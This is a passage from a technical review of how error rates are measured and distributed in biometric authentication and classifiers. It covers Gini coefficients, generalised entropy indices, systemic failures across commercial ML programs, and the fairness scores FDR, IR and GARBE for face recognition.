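The survey also covered how researchers measured their error rates. Many trained their classifiers on samples drawn at random from the whole recording, so the training data included a user's later behavior. Many also used the attacker's own samples as training examples of "other people", which is realistic only if the attacker is a known colleague. Thirteen of the 25 papers did at least one of these things, and another six did not explain their method. On Eberz's data, random selection lowered the equal error rate (EER) by up to 81%, and including the attacker lowered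 it by up to 63%. Random selection left the distribution of errors almost unchanged, so it distorts the scale-invariant Gini coefficient much less than the EER.

Many of the 16 datasets are similar. Eleven are of eye movements, and six of those come from one experiment, analysed over three time spans with and without pupil diameter. Of the other five, one is of touchscreen swipes by 41 people, two are of mouse movements, and two are of walking, recorded by a phone's motion sensor. The table below shows seven of the 16. The column for two checks is calculated from the EER and standard deviations in the thesis, using the formula above.

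| Dataset | EER | FMR Gini | Pairs always accepted | Attackers passing two checks | FNMR Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movements, one session | 6.9% | 0.92 | 2% | 5% | 0.93 |
| The same without pupil diameter | 19.8% | 0.77 | 9% | 15% | 0.80 |
| Eye movements, web browsing | 0.9% | 0.96 | 0% | 0.2% | 0.90 |
| Touchscreen, between sessions | 3.0% | 0.75 | 0% | 0.3% | 0.55 |
| Mouse, own computers | 9.2% | 0.89 | 2% | 5% | 0.85 |
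| Walking, first set | 8.4% | 0.87 | 0% | 6% | 0.87 |
| Walking, second set | 28.4% | 0.59 | 12% | 22% | 0.87 |

False rejections were most evenly spread for touch, with a Gini of 0.55, and most concentrated for eye movements within one session, with a Gini of 0.93. Only 5% of touch users had no false rejections, compared with 93% of eye-movement users. Since the eye-movement test had about 30 users, two people had all the errors. If the system had rejected those two every time, the mean FNMR would be 6.7%, the standard deviation 25 percentage points and the Gini 0.93, which closely matches the reported values of about 7%, 25 points and 0.93. The average therefore describes nobody in the test, because the system rejected two users almost every time and never falsely rejected the rest. In the web-browsing test, one user out of ten had all the false rejections.

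Eberz suggests that poor calibration of the eye tracker or frequent head movements may explain these cases. The samples are too small to determine what share of people would be affected in normal use. Two people account for the whole FNMR, so one more or one fewer such person would change the average by half.

The table gives reasons to doubt Eberz's rule that a low Gini is better for false matches. The second walking set has the lowest FMR Gini of all 16 datasets, yet it has the highest EER and the largest share of pairs in which the system always accepted the attacker. Web browsing has one of the highest Ginis, but no attacker in that test succeeded more than 29% of the time against any victim. An attacker with a 29% chance per check has less than a 1% chance of passing four checks. A few pairs had most of the false matches in the web browsing test, but there were very few false matches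 in total. The Gini alone therefore cannot show whether any attacker can avoid detection indefinitely.

Eberz considered reporting the share of pairs that are always accepted but thought it too sensitive to small differences, because with few samples per person an FMR of 100% may not differ meaningfully from one of 98%. The share of attackers who pass two or more checks avoids this problem, since a pair at 98% counts almost as much as a pair at 100%.

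### Did pupil diameter make the system less secure?

The 2017 paper concludes that developers who blindly minimise the EER can end up with a less secure system. For example, adding pupil diameter to the eye-movement system cut the EER within a session from 19.8% to 6.9% but raised the FMR Gini from 0.77 to 0.92. According to Eberz, pupil size is fairly stable, so it separates most people well but consistently confuses people whose pupils are about the same size.

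The same results contradict this reading. With pupil diameter, the share of pairs in which the attacker always succeeded fell from 9% to 2%, or from roughly 80 pairs to roughly 20. It also fell between sessions (from 3% to 2%) and over two weeks (from 5% to 1%). The share of attackers who would survive two checks fell by more than half in all three cases. The Gini rose because the other false matches fell even faster than the persistent ones. It also could not have exceeded 0.80 before, because the mean FMR was 19.8%. The Gini rose from 0.77 to 0.92, but when each value is divided by its maximum possible value, as Permanyer and colleagues propose, the rise is only from 0.96 to 0.99.

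Chapter 3 of the thesis tests this more directly on the same recordings. It sets the threshold so that the system never rejects a legitimate user and then counts the attackers the system never detects. The results below are for the eye tracker's full speed of 500 measurements a second.

| | EER with pupil diameter | EER without | Undetected attackers with | Undetected attackers without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
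| One session | 1.00% | 1.29% | 15.4% | 51.8% |
| Between sessions | 2.06% | 2.44% | 8.2% | 42.9% |
| Over two weeks | 3.92% | 3.67% | 2.7% | 31.7% |

Between sessions, removing pupil diameter barely changed the EER, but five times as many attackers went undetected. The median time to catch an attacker rose from 27.5 seconds to more than six minutes. Over two weeks, removing it improved the EER slightly, but the share of undetected attackers rose from 2.7% to 31.7%. The chapter relies on the EER result when it advises against using pupil diameter for long periods without regular retraining. Eberz repeated the comparison at three lower measurement speeds. Without pupil diameter, more attackers went undetected in all 12 combinations of speed and time span, although the EER improved in five of them.

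"Never detected" means not detected during the recording, so longer sessions would catch some of the remaining attackers. The two chapters also give different EERs for the same recordings (1.00% and 6.90% within a session), so only comparisons within each chapter are reliable. Still, all the comparisons support the same conclusion. Eberz was right that the EER is a poor guide to how many attackers escape, but pupil diameter is one feature that stops far more of them than the EER suggests.

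There are better reasons to be wary of pupil diameter. An attacker could shrink their own pupils with a bright light. Pupils also respond to the brightness of the screen. When Eberz trained the system on people reading a bright page and tested it on people watching a dark video, or the reverse, the EER approached 50%, which is no better than guessing. Correcting for brightness reduced it to 18.7%.

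### Who benefits when false rejections are concentrated?

Eberz prefers false rejections to be concentrated on a few users (see the previous section) because a system that rejects everyone 5% of the time is largely useless for continuous checking, while one that always rejects the same 5% of people still works for everyone else, provided the rejected people get another method.

This is a good argument about the total amount of disruption, but it ignores the burden the remedy places on users. People who need another method have to realise that the fault is not theirs, ask for help and then use something that may be slower or less secure, such as a password. Doddington and colleagues saw goats as an especially important problem for entry control, where the system must reliably accept every user. The same people may also be rejected repeatedly. Hicklin and colleagues list manual labour, age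 and small physical size as characteristics known or believed to make fingerprints harder to match, and someone with worn fingertips may have trouble with every scanner. A workplace may have a low average error rate even though a few employees always need a supervisor to let them in. If those employees are mostly the older cleaners, the workplace has a discrimination problem.

The argument also holds only if the operator can identify the affected people early and they remain the same. Eberz's own eye-movement data cast doubt on this. The share of users with no false rejections fell from 93% within a session to 74% over two weeks, while the EER rose only from 6.9% to 8.4%. An operator who gave passwords to the two people with trouble on the first day would have missed most of those who had trouble later. Concentration is therefore a benefit only when the same people stay affected and have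 a good alternative; otherwise, it mainly makes the problem easier for the majority to ignore.

### Would histograms of the scores be better?

In *Robust Performance Metrics for Authentication Systems* (2019), Sugrim, Liu and colleagues made a different criticism of the field's metrics. They examined 38 recently proposed authentication systems and found flaws in how 36 of them reported performance. One of their examples compares a signature system with a keystroke system that has a slightly higher EER (19.8% against 18.5%). With thresholds set so that both have an FMR of 10%, the signature system accepts only 60% of genuine attempts and the keystroke system accepts 78%, so a buyer who needed that FMR but chose by EER would get the worse system for that purpose.

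Sugrim and colleagues propose that researchers publish the ROC curve together with a "frequency count of scores", which is two histograms on the same axis, one for authorised users' scores and one for everyone else's. The bars show raw counts instead of percentages, so readers can see whether impostor trials far outnumbered genuine ones, an imbalance that can make accuracy look better than it is. Errors come from the region where the histograms overlap, and readers can check the errors at any threshold.

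The histograms are a clear improvement on a single number, but they do not show whether a few users account for most of the errors. Suppose ten people make ten genuine attempts each, and ten of the 100 scores fall below the threshold. The histogram looks the same whether each person had one low score or one person had all ten. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to publish a histogram for each user or label every score with an anonymous user number.

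Sugrim and colleagues also reject the Gini coefficient that Eberz and co-authors had recommended two years earlier, but they mistakenly define it as the ROC Gini described in the previous section. They object that it shares the flaws of the area under the curve. The objection is correct for the ROC Gini, which also pools everyone's scores, but doesn't apply to the inequality measure that Eberz and co-authors recommended. The walking and web-browsing results above show that the inequality measure has a different weakness.

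### What researchers report now

The 2017 recommendation to report a Gini coefficient alongside the average did not become standard, even among the people who made it. In *FETA*, Georgiev, Eberz and colleagues (2022) collected swipes from 515 people over 31 days and reviewed 30 earlier studies of touch-based authentication. They acknowledge the argument that the equal error rate (EER) does not adequately describe systematic errors, but they call it a generally accepted measure of average performance and use the mean EER for their main results. They focused on the other subject of the 2017 study, the choices that make error rates look too low. They found that 80% of the earlier studies had included the attacker's data in training. In a common type of evaluation, the flawed choices together changed the EER by 8.9 percentage points.

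Some newer work looks at individual users. The 2025 review of recognition by Wi-Fi signals, mentioned in the previous section, applies the Gini coefficient to per-user error rates. Parkinson and colleagues tried weighting participants equally in their 2026 keystroke study, but this does not show how much participants differed. Two papers are too few to show how common per-user reporting has become. Anyone who can calculate an average FNMR from labelled trials already has the data to report one for each person.

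## Can one index measure inequality both between groups and between individuals?

Neither group error rates nor per-user error rates show how much of the inequality between people comes from the groups they belong to. Economists face the same problem when they ask how much of a country's income inequality lies between regions and how much within them. The generalised entropy indices, a family of inequality measures, split exactly into a between-group part and a within-group part. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari et al., 2018) proposed using them to decide which of two unfair classifiers is more unfair.

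### Turning decisions into benefits

An inequality index needs a quantity that people can have more or less of. Speicher and colleagues use a score they call the benefit, which suits decisions with a desirable outcome, such as a loan:

benefit = prediction − true label + 1

The prediction is 1 if the classifier approves the applicant and 0 if it doesn't. The true label is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 otherwise. The benefit is the prediction minus the true label, plus 1, so a correct decision has a benefit of 1, a wrongful rejection 0 and a wrongful approval 2. Adding 1 keeps benefits from being negative, because many inequality indices don't work with negative values.

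For n people with benefits b₁ to bₙ and a mean benefit μ, the generalised entropy index with parameter α is

GE(α) = Σᵢ [(bᵢ/μ)^α − 1] / (nα(α − 1))

The index is zero when everyone has the same benefit, and it meets the same four requirements as the uncorrected Gini coefficient. The formula is undefined when α is 0 or 1, so economists use its limits there, which are the mean log deviation at 0 and the Theil index at 1. When α is 2, the value Speicher and colleagues used in their experiments, the index is the variance of the benefits divided by twice the square of their mean.

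*Impacts of Individual Fairness on Group Fairness* (2022) notes that a higher α makes the index more sensitive to inequality at the top of the distribution. If the mean benefit is 1, a wrongful approval counts as much as a wrongful rejection when α is 2, twice as much when α is 3, and about a sixth as much when α is 0.5. When α is 0 or less, a single wrongful rejection makes the index infinite.

### The exact split

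Suppose group g has n_g members, a mean benefit of μ_g and an index of GE_g(α) among its own members. The overall index is the sum of two parts:

within groups = Σ_g (n_g/n) (μ_g/μ)^α GE_g(α)

between groups = Σ_g (n_g/n) [(μ_g/μ)^α − 1] / (α(α − 1))

The between-group part is the value the index would have if every person received their group's mean benefit.

For example, suppose a bank decides on four applicants from group P and four from group Q. It makes no mistakes in group P but wrongly rejects one person in group Q, so the benefits are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, 1, 1, 1. With α at 2, the index is 0.071, of which 0.010 is between groups. The bank then closes the gap in average benefit by approving someone in group Q who won't repay. Group Q's benefits become 2, 0, 1, 1, both groups have a mean of 1, and the between-group part is zero. But the overall index has risen:

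GE(2) = [(2² − 1) + (0² − 1)] / (8 × 2) = 0.125

The six people with a benefit of 1 add nothing to the sum. Group Q has an index of 0.25 and contains half the people, so inequality within the group accounts for the whole 0.125.

The between-group part also depends on the sizes of the groups, which Speicher and colleagues count as an advantage over simple gaps. In their example, one group makes up 70% of the people and the other 30%. One classifier has false positive rates of 80% in the larger group and 60% in the smaller, and a second classifier has the reverse. A correct decision has a benefit of 1 and a false positive has a benefit of 0. The gap is 20 points for both classifiers, but the between-group part is 0.06 for the first and 0.04 for the second. The variance between the groups is the same for both. The second classifier has a lower between-group part only because it makes fewer errors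 overall, so the classifier with the higher error rate in the smaller group scores better.

### Why the Gini coefficient doesn't split

The eight benefits after the bank's change have a Gini of 0.219. The Gini adds up differences between pairs of people. Pairs within group Q contribute 0.094, and pairs with one person from each group contribute 0.125. The cross-group differences don't vanish even though the two groups have equal means, because group P's benefits lie between group Q's lowest and highest. If everyone in one group had a higher benefit than everyone in the other, the cross-group differences would depend only on the two means, and the Gini would split into a between-group part and a within-group part.

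Economists call this remainder the overlap term. Lambert and Decoster, in *The Gini Coefficient Reveals More*, proved that scaling up the incomes of the poorer of two groups increases the overlap term, which peaks when the groups' mean incomes are equal. The Gini is therefore hardest to interpret at that point.

Some analysts subtract within-group inequality from total inequality and treat the remainder as between-group inequality. Komarova (2026), in *Understanding Classical Decomposability of Inequality Measures*, shows that this can hide a real gap between groups. In one of her examples, translated into error rates, one group has two users with rates of 0% and 10%, and another has a single user with a rate of 10%. The overall Gini is 0.333. The first group's Gini is 0.5, and weighting it by that group's two-thirds share of users also gives 0.333. The subtraction therefore gives a between-group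 inequality of zero, although the second group's average error rate is 10% and the first's is 5%.

Heikkuri and Schief (2026), in *Subgroup Decomposition of the Gini Coefficient*, derived a different split of the Gini into within-group and between-group parts that always sum to the total, and proved that it is the only split that satisfies their axioms. But the between-group part does not measure only gaps in average error rates. By Komarova's account of the three-person case, if one group has two users with error rates of 5% and 15% and another has one user with a rate of 10%, the Gini is 0.222 and half of it is between groups, even though both groups average 10%.

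### Does closing the gap between groups raise inequality within them?

Speicher and colleagues tested their index on two datasets. The Adult dataset contains 44,434 people after filtering, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The COMPAS arrest dataset contains 5,786 people, and the favourable prediction is that a defendant won't reoffend. They trained three common types of classifier and varied the threshold for a favourable decision. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the overall index reached about 0.6, but the between-group part for groups defined by race and gender never exceeded 0.01. The between-group share grew when they divided people more finely, as the mathematics predicts, because splitting a group can never reduce the between-group part.

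They then applied an existing method that narrows the gap in false negative rates between white and non-white defendants. As they tightened its constraint, inequality among white defendants rose almost continuously. Over part of the range, the overall index rose too, so narrowing the gap between groups made the benefits more unequal overall.

A larger test suggests that this side effect is common but often small. *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures* (Dentcheva and Tian, 2026) compared several methods over 100 runs on Adult and on US census data about public health insurance. Every method that constrained groups' rates to be similar increased inequality within groups. The increases were below 0.4% on the insurance data, but on Adult, constraining both error rates to be similar for men and women increased within-group inequality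 by about 8%.

Dentcheva and Tian's own method penalises above-average losses during training instead of forcing the groups' rates together. It reduced inequality within groups by 3% to 6% on Adult and by 10% to 11% on the insurance data. Their results show that narrowing the gap between groups need not increase inequality within them. After training on Californian data, the method was less accurate than a standard classifier in Texas, Florida and Georgia, but more accurate in the other five states they tested.

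### Is a wrongful approval a benefit?

The most obvious objection to Speicher and colleagues' index is that it treats a false positive as a gain. A defendant released by mistake may well be glad, but a borrower who gets a loan they can't repay may not be. In a police face search, a false positive harms the person wrongly matched. Speicher and colleagues reply that the benefits should depend on the context, and they list alternatives, including a benefit of 1 for any correct decision and 0 for any error.

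With the paper's main choice of benefits, a very inaccurate classifier can get a better (lower) index than an accurate one. In an example adapted from the paper's appendix, 10% of applicants would repay and the classifier cannot tell them apart from the rest. Rejecting everyone is right 90% of the time and gives an index of 0.056. Approving everyone is right only 10% of the time but gives an index of 0.012, because most people then have the same benefit of 2. Reducing the benefit of a wrongful approval to 1.5 doesn't solve the problem, because the index for approving everyone falls further, to 0.005.

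*Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) objects to measuring inequality alone. It compares a model that gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each with one that gives them 0.78, 0.90, 0.92, 1.10 and 1.30. Any inequality index favours the equal model, although four people would gain from the other and the fifth would lose only 0.02. Preferring the equal model is close to the levelling down that Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise.

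Their alternative is to measure welfare, which they define as the average of each person's benefit raised to a power r between 0 and 1:

welfare = (b₁^r + b₂^r + … + bₙ^r) / n

The power makes extra benefit count for less when a person already has a lot. The measure represents how a cautious person would choose a model without knowing whose place they will occupy. With r at 0.5, the equal model scores 0.894 and the unequal one 0.996. If two models have the same mean benefit, welfare ranks them in the same order as the Atkinson index does, so it still favours the more equal one.

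Developers can also require a minimum level of welfare during training. When Heidari and colleagues did this on COMPAS, with a benefit of 1.5 for false positives, a higher minimum reduced inequality and the gap in false negative rates between racial groups, but also lowered accuracy. Welfare is highest when everyone gets the favourable label, so requiring a minimum strengthens the objection about false positives. The requirement is useful only alongside a measure of accuracy, and only where the favourable label helps the person who receives it.

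### Bad luck or a high risk of error?

Even with better-chosen benefits, an index calculated from one decision per person cannot show whether errors are concentrated on particular people. Suppose a correct decision has a benefit of 1 and an error 0. If a share e of the people get a wrong decision, then

GE(2) = e / (2(1 − e))

The overall index only restates the average error rate. It is 0.056 for an error rate of 10%, whether everyone has the same 10% risk of an error or a tenth of people are certain to get one. With Speicher and colleagues' original benefits, the index also depends only on how many people the classifier wrongly rejects and how many it wrongly approves.

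This also helps explain why the between-group part is so small in their experiments. Suppose two groups of equal size have error rates of 10% and 30%, and everyone in a group runs the same risk. The index is 0.125, of which only 0.008, or about 6%, is between groups. The other 94% counts as inequality within groups, even though risk does not vary within them. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) still describes the within-group part as a measure of individual fairness. That is defensible if fairness concerns outcomes, since two equally deserving applicants did get different decisions. But a small between-group share does not show that a gap between groups is unimportant.

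Repeated decisions can separate luck from risk because they give each person an error rate. *Average Individual Fairness* (2019) uses this idea to define fairness. It considers many classification tasks applied to the same people, where a person's error rate is their chance of getting a wrong label on a randomly chosen task. A set of classifiers is fair if nearly everyone's error rate is close to a common value.

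The generalised entropy index can then measure how concentrated the errors are, if the analyst treats each person as a group and each decision as a member of that group. The table shows the expected split for ten decisions per person, an overall error rate of 10% and α = 2.

| | Between people | Within people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a 10% risk each time | 0.006 | 0.050 | 0.056 |
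| A tenth of people always fail | 0.056 | 0 | 0.056 |

With 100 decisions per person, the 0.006 that chance produces would shrink to 0.0006, while the 0.056 would stay the same. The method only works if the decisions are at least partly independent. If a bank runs the same program on the same application ten times, it will get the same answer each time, which won't help it estimate how much of the inequality is due to chance.

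### People failed by every system

Repeated decisions can also come from different systems. A job applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can still get a job at another, unless all the others make the same mistake. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with ten excellent candidates and three companies that each wrongly reject two of them. Each company's error rate is 20% whichever two it rejects, but if all three reject the same two candidates, those two get no offers, whereas if they reject different people, all ten get offers.

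Toups and colleagues record such outcomes in a grid with a row for each person and a column for each system, and enter a 1 wherever the system is wrong. A row of all 1s is a systemic failure. They compare the share of systemic failures with the share expected if the systems erred independently, which is the product of their error rates.

They applied this measure to commercial programs from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, using predictions collected from 2020 to 2022. They compared three programs on each of 11 datasets. The table shows five of these datasets, and its last column is calculated from the published error rates.

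| Dataset and task | Best program's error | Worst program's error | All three wrong | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFNET, emotion in faces | 27.7% | 35.9% | 17.8% | 3.2% |
| DIGIT, spoken commands | 21.7% | 47.2% | 12.9% | 2.7% |
| FLUENT, spoken commands | 1.9% | 8.1% | 1.0% | 0.004% |
| WAIMAI, sentiment of reviews | 11.0% | 18.1% | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| IMDB, sentiment of reviews | 13.6% | 48.4% | 4.3% | 1.4% |

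Systemic failures were more common on all 11 datasets than they would have been if the programs had erred independently. Typically, when the best program was wrong, the other two were also wrong about half the time, so switching to a competitor would often not have helped. Similarly, the seven detectors of AI-written text all misjudged the same 18 essays.

However, systems can fail together more often than independence predicts simply because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose a quarter of cases have an error rate of 35% and the rest have 1.7%, for an average of 10%. Three programs that err independently on each case would all fail on about 1.1% of cases, eleven times the 0.1% expected from their average error rates. Toups and colleagues chose not to correct for difficulty because what is hard for a program may be easy for a person, and because someone whom every system fails is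 harmed whatever the cause. The datasets also consist of separate images, recordings and reviews, so a systemic failure on one recording does not show that the speaker would always be misunderstood. Similarly, most failed fingerprint matches came from particular prints rather than particular people.

Updates to the programs did little to fix these cases. Toups and colleagues looked at every instance in which a program's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point in a year. On average, the program's two competitors also made 27% of the errors it could have corrected, but only 10% of the improvement came from those shared errors. When Amazon's program improved on WAIMAI between 2020 and 2021, it corrected 78 systemic failures and created 78 new ones.

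Toups and colleagues also examined two programs and two dermatologists who judged whether 656 skin lesions were malignant. The dermatologists' errors coincided more than the programs' did, but to a similar degree for all skin tones. On the darkest skin, both programs failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than if their errors were independent, and on the lightest skin, 1.5 points less often. The sample is small, but comparing each program's average error rate by skin tone would not have revealed this difference.

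### Would more varied systems help?

Building systems differently should help if they fail on the same people because they share components, but it may not if the cases are hard for every system. Toups and colleagues found some evidence that difficulty contributes. On one set of faces, joint failures were more common when human labellers disagreed about the emotion, though they also occurred when the labellers agreed. On the skin images that both dermatologists judged correctly, the programs' errors coincided no more often than by chance. The researchers could not test whether shared components also contributed, because companies disclose too little about how they build their products.

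Algorithmic monoculture is the use of the same or similar algorithms by many decision-makers. The review *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) describes a dilemma. Equally accurate models often disagree about individuals, which makes the choice of model arbitrary for the person affected. If all banks adopt the same model, the disagreement disappears, but an applicant rejected by one bank is rejected by all of them. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Bommasani and others as evidence that systems with shared pre-trained components tend to exclude the same people.

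In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture, a concept Raghavan helped to formalise five years earlier, raises the risk of systemic exclusion. The commercial data cannot settle the disagreement, because they show that errors coincide but not why. A better test would compare two sets of equally accurate systems on the same people, one whose members are known to share components and one whose members do not.

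## Why do fairness measures rank the same face recognition systems differently?

Testers of face recognition usually report a false match rate (FMR) and a false non-match rate (FNMR) for each demographic group. Eight groups give 16 numbers per system, which is too many for a buyer comparing a hundred systems. Researchers have proposed scores that condense these rates into one number, but different scores often rank the same systems differently for fairness. Much of the difference comes from whether a score compares the groups' error rates by subtraction or by division.

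Suppose system X has error rates of 1%, 2% and 4% for three groups of equal size, and system Y has rates of 0.1%, 0.1% and 1% for the same groups.

| | System X | System Y | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest difference | 3 points | 0.9 points | Y |
| Largest ratio | 4 | 10 | X |
| Corrected Gini coefficient | 0.43 | 0.75 | X |

Y makes fewer errors for every group, so nobody has a reason to prefer X. But moving from X to Y reduces errors by a smaller factor for the worst-served group, so the ratio and the Gini coefficient get worse, as the Gini did after the earlier update that helped both groups. The difference improves because it shrinks whenever everyone's errors shrink by the same factor, so it partly measures accuracy.

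### Three scores

De Freitas Pereira and Marcel proposed the first score of this kind for biometric verification, the Fairness Discrepancy Rate (FDR), in 2020. Let A be the largest difference in FMR between any two groups at the system's threshold, and B the largest difference in FNMR. Then

FDR = 1 − [αA + (1 − α)B]

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much false matches count. A score of 1 means all groups have the same two error rates. The score reaches 0 only if the system accepts everybody in one group and rejects everybody in another.

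Scientists at NIST proposed the Inequity Rate (IR) in 2021, which uses ratios:

IR = (highest FMR / lowest FMR)^α × (highest FNMR / lowest FNMR)^(1 − α)

Here 1 means equality, and higher values are worse. The following year, Howard and colleagues introduced the Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability (GARBE), a weighted sum of two corrected Gini coefficients:

GARBE = α × Gini of FMRs + (1 − α) × Gini of FNMRs

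GARBE runs from 0 for equality to 1 when one group has all the errors of both kinds.

Subtracting and dividing error rates can also lead to opposite conclusions about whether changing a single system's threshold made it fairer, as in the police test. The table uses the unfair three-group synthetic system from the first section. The FDR values are as published and match equal weights on the two errors. The ratio and the Gini are calculated here from the FNMRs alone, because most of the published FMRs round to zero.

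| Target FMR | FNMR of the three groups | FDR | Largest ratio | Corrected Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1%, 0.9%, 7.1% | 0.963 | 71 | 0.86 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.6%, 9.2%, 30.4% | 0.855 | 19 | 0.70 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 11.4%, 32.1%, 61.4% | 0.750 | 5.4 | 0.48 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 36.9%, 63.7%, 85.5% | 0.756 | 2.3 | 0.26 |

As the threshold rises, the FDR mostly gets worse, while the ratio and the Gini improve at every step. At the strictest setting, the system rejects more than a third of genuine attempts even in its best-served group. The ratio is low there because error rates can't exceed 100%, so the worst-served group's rate must be less than three times the best-served group's. At the loosest setting, the FDR is 0.963, which is close to perfect, even though the system rejects genuine attempts from one group 71 times as often as from another.

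### What the weight on false matches does

The right weight depends on how the system will be used. In a police search, a false match can get an innocent person arrested, while a false non-match can leave a suspect at large. At an office door, a false match lets in an intruder, while a false non-match is mostly a nuisance. Even if an evaluator considers the two errors equally serious and sets α to 0.5, the equal weights do not give the errors equal influence.

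Howard and colleagues describe an algorithm whose FNMR ranged from 1.29% to 6.54% across groups and whose FMR ranged from 0.001% to about 0.05%. The largest differences are 5.25 percentage points for false non-matches and 0.049 points for false matches. With α at 0.5, the FDR is 0.974. Eliminating the 50-fold gap in false matches would raise the FDR by less than 0.0003. The two errors would influence this algorithm's score equally only if α were about 0.99.

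The Inequity Rate largely avoids this problem because a ratio does not depend on how rare the errors are. For the same algorithm, the ratios are 50 for false matches and about 5 for false non-matches, which gives an Inequity Rate of about 16 when the two are weighted equally.

GARBE also puts the two errors on a common scale, but false matches tend to be less equally distributed than false non-matches. Across the algorithms that Howard and colleagues examined, the median Gini coefficient was 0.74 for FMRs and 0.33 for FNMRs. For an algorithm with those two values, false matches would account for about 70% of the GARBE score at equal weights. This may suit a police force, but an evaluator who wanted the two errors to contribute equally would need to give false matches a weight well below 0.5.

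### The comparison of 126 algorithms

To see how the scores behave on real error rates, Howard and colleagues copied by hand the results for 126 algorithms from an annex to NIST's 2019 report. The algorithms compared police booking photographs of people in eight groups defined by race and sex. NIST set each algorithm's threshold to give an FMR of 1 in 100,000 in one group, then applied that threshold to all eight.

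| | Fairness Discrepancy Rate | Inequity Rate | GARBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value for perfect equality | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Worst possible value | 0 | No limit | 1 |
| Results at equal weights | Over 95% between 0.9 and 1 | 2.4 to 26.4 | 0.165 to 0.618 |
| One group has no errors of one kind | Can be calculated | Cannot be calculated | Can be calculated |

Howard and colleagues judged the scores by three criteria. At normal weights, the two kinds of error should contribute to the score as users would expect. The scale should have recognisable reference points, such as a minimum and maximum, and the score should work when a group has no errors. Only GARBE meets all three criteria. The FDR fails the first, since false matches made up half of the typical score only at a weight of about 0.99. The Inequity Rate fails the other two. Its highest value in the study was 63.1, but the scale has no maximum,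 so a given value is hard to interpret or compare between studies.

The narrow range of FDR values is mostly a presentation problem, because a buyer can still rank algorithms whose scores differ only in the third decimal place. The unequal influence of the two errors is more serious. When both errors are given equal weight, differences in false non-matches determine the ranking almost entirely. That ranking is a poor basis for choosing police software, because the largest gaps between groups in face recognition are in false matches.

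The criteria test whether a score is easy to interpret, not whether it favours systems that treat people well. GARBE scores system X better than system Y, even though Y is better for every group. It also reaches its maximum for any system whose errors all fall on one group, however rare those errors are. If no group has any errors of one kind, the formula divides zero by zero, so even GARBE needs a convention for that case.

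### Choosing by fairness and accuracy together

Howard and colleagues do not recommend choosing by GARBE alone. An algorithm that rejects every comparison has an FMR of 0% and an FNMR of 100% in every group, so its error rates are equal across groups even though it is useless. They therefore plotted each algorithm's GARBE score against its overall FNMR and kept the algorithms that no other beat on both measures, called the Pareto frontier. This reduced the 126 algorithms to 9. The most accurate, from DiDi, had an FNMR of about 0.22% and a GARBE score of about 0.54. One from Intellifusion had an FNMR of 0.38% and a score of 0.37. They leave the buyer to decide whether the improvement in GARBE justifies the additional rejections.

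This method is a sensible way to shorten a list, but it can keep systems that nobody should choose. It would keep both X and Y, because Y has the lower overall error (0.4% against 2.3%) and X has the lower Gini. A buyer who first removed any system that another beats in every group would discard X. This rule applies the "no unnecessary harm" condition of Martinez and colleagues to a list of products. The buyer should apply it to both kinds of error, because Howard and colleagues' measure of accuracy covers only false non-matches. An algorithm with high FMRs in every group could score well on both axes of their chart.

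The scores also depend on how testers divide people into groups. Howard and colleagues warn that merging groups can lower the Gini, as when error counts of 5, 5 and 10 become 10 and 10. For false non-matches, merging can never increase the largest difference or the largest ratio between groups, because the merged group's rate lies between the rates of its parts. The effect on false matches is less predictable. If testers merge men and women into one group, its impostor pairs now include pairs of a man and a woman, which rarely match. The merged group's FMR can therefore fall below both original rates, which can increase the ratio between groups.

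*Beyond base metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) describes combining many subgroup results into one number as an often overlooked modelling choice. In the comparison of X and Y, the error rates and the groups stayed the same, but changing how the error rates were combined changed which system ranked first.

### The summary columns that NIST publishes

NIST publishes several draft summary measures in its tables for one-to-one algorithms, last updated in March 2025. Some of them divide the worst group's rate by either the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) or the geometric mean of the groups' rates. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of the n rates, and it gives very low rates more influence. The table below applies NIST's main measures to systems X and Y.

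| Measure | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest group error | 1% | 0.1% |
| Highest group error | 4% | 1% |
| Highest / lowest | 4 | 10 |
| Highest / arithmetic mean | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Highest / geometric mean | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Average distance from the geometric mean, in powers of ten | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Gini coefficient, uncorrected | 0.29 | 0.50 |

System X's distance of 0.20 in powers of ten means that a typical group's error rate differs from the geometric mean by a factor of about 1.6. For system Y, the factor is about 2.8. X scores better on every measure that compares groups with one another, and only the two plain error rates show that Y is the better system. A reader of NIST's tables should therefore look at the worst group's error rate before any of the ratios.

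NIST does not combine false matches and false non-matches into one score, and notes that their relative importance depends heavily on the application. Readers can't properly combine them from NIST's tables either, because the two kinds of error come from different tests. The FNMR table comes from comparing airport immigration photos with portraits. It divides people only by region of birth, instead of into the FMR table's 50 groups, and uses a stricter threshold, at which the overall FMR is 0.00001. The three combined scores all require both error rates at the same threshold.

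NIST explained its choice of measures in a 2022 report, IR 8429. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, NIST added two criteria to Howard and colleagues' three and found no measure that met all five perfectly. The leading candidate was the highest rate divided by the geometric mean of the groups' rates. The original Inequity Rate divided by the lowest rate, which is not robust, as Solano, Peña and colleagues (2024) note in *Comprehensive Equity Index (CEI)*. With 50 groups, the lowest rate may be estimated from very few false matches. If chance halves that estimate, the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest doubles, while the ratio of the highest rate to the geometric mean rises by only 1.4%.

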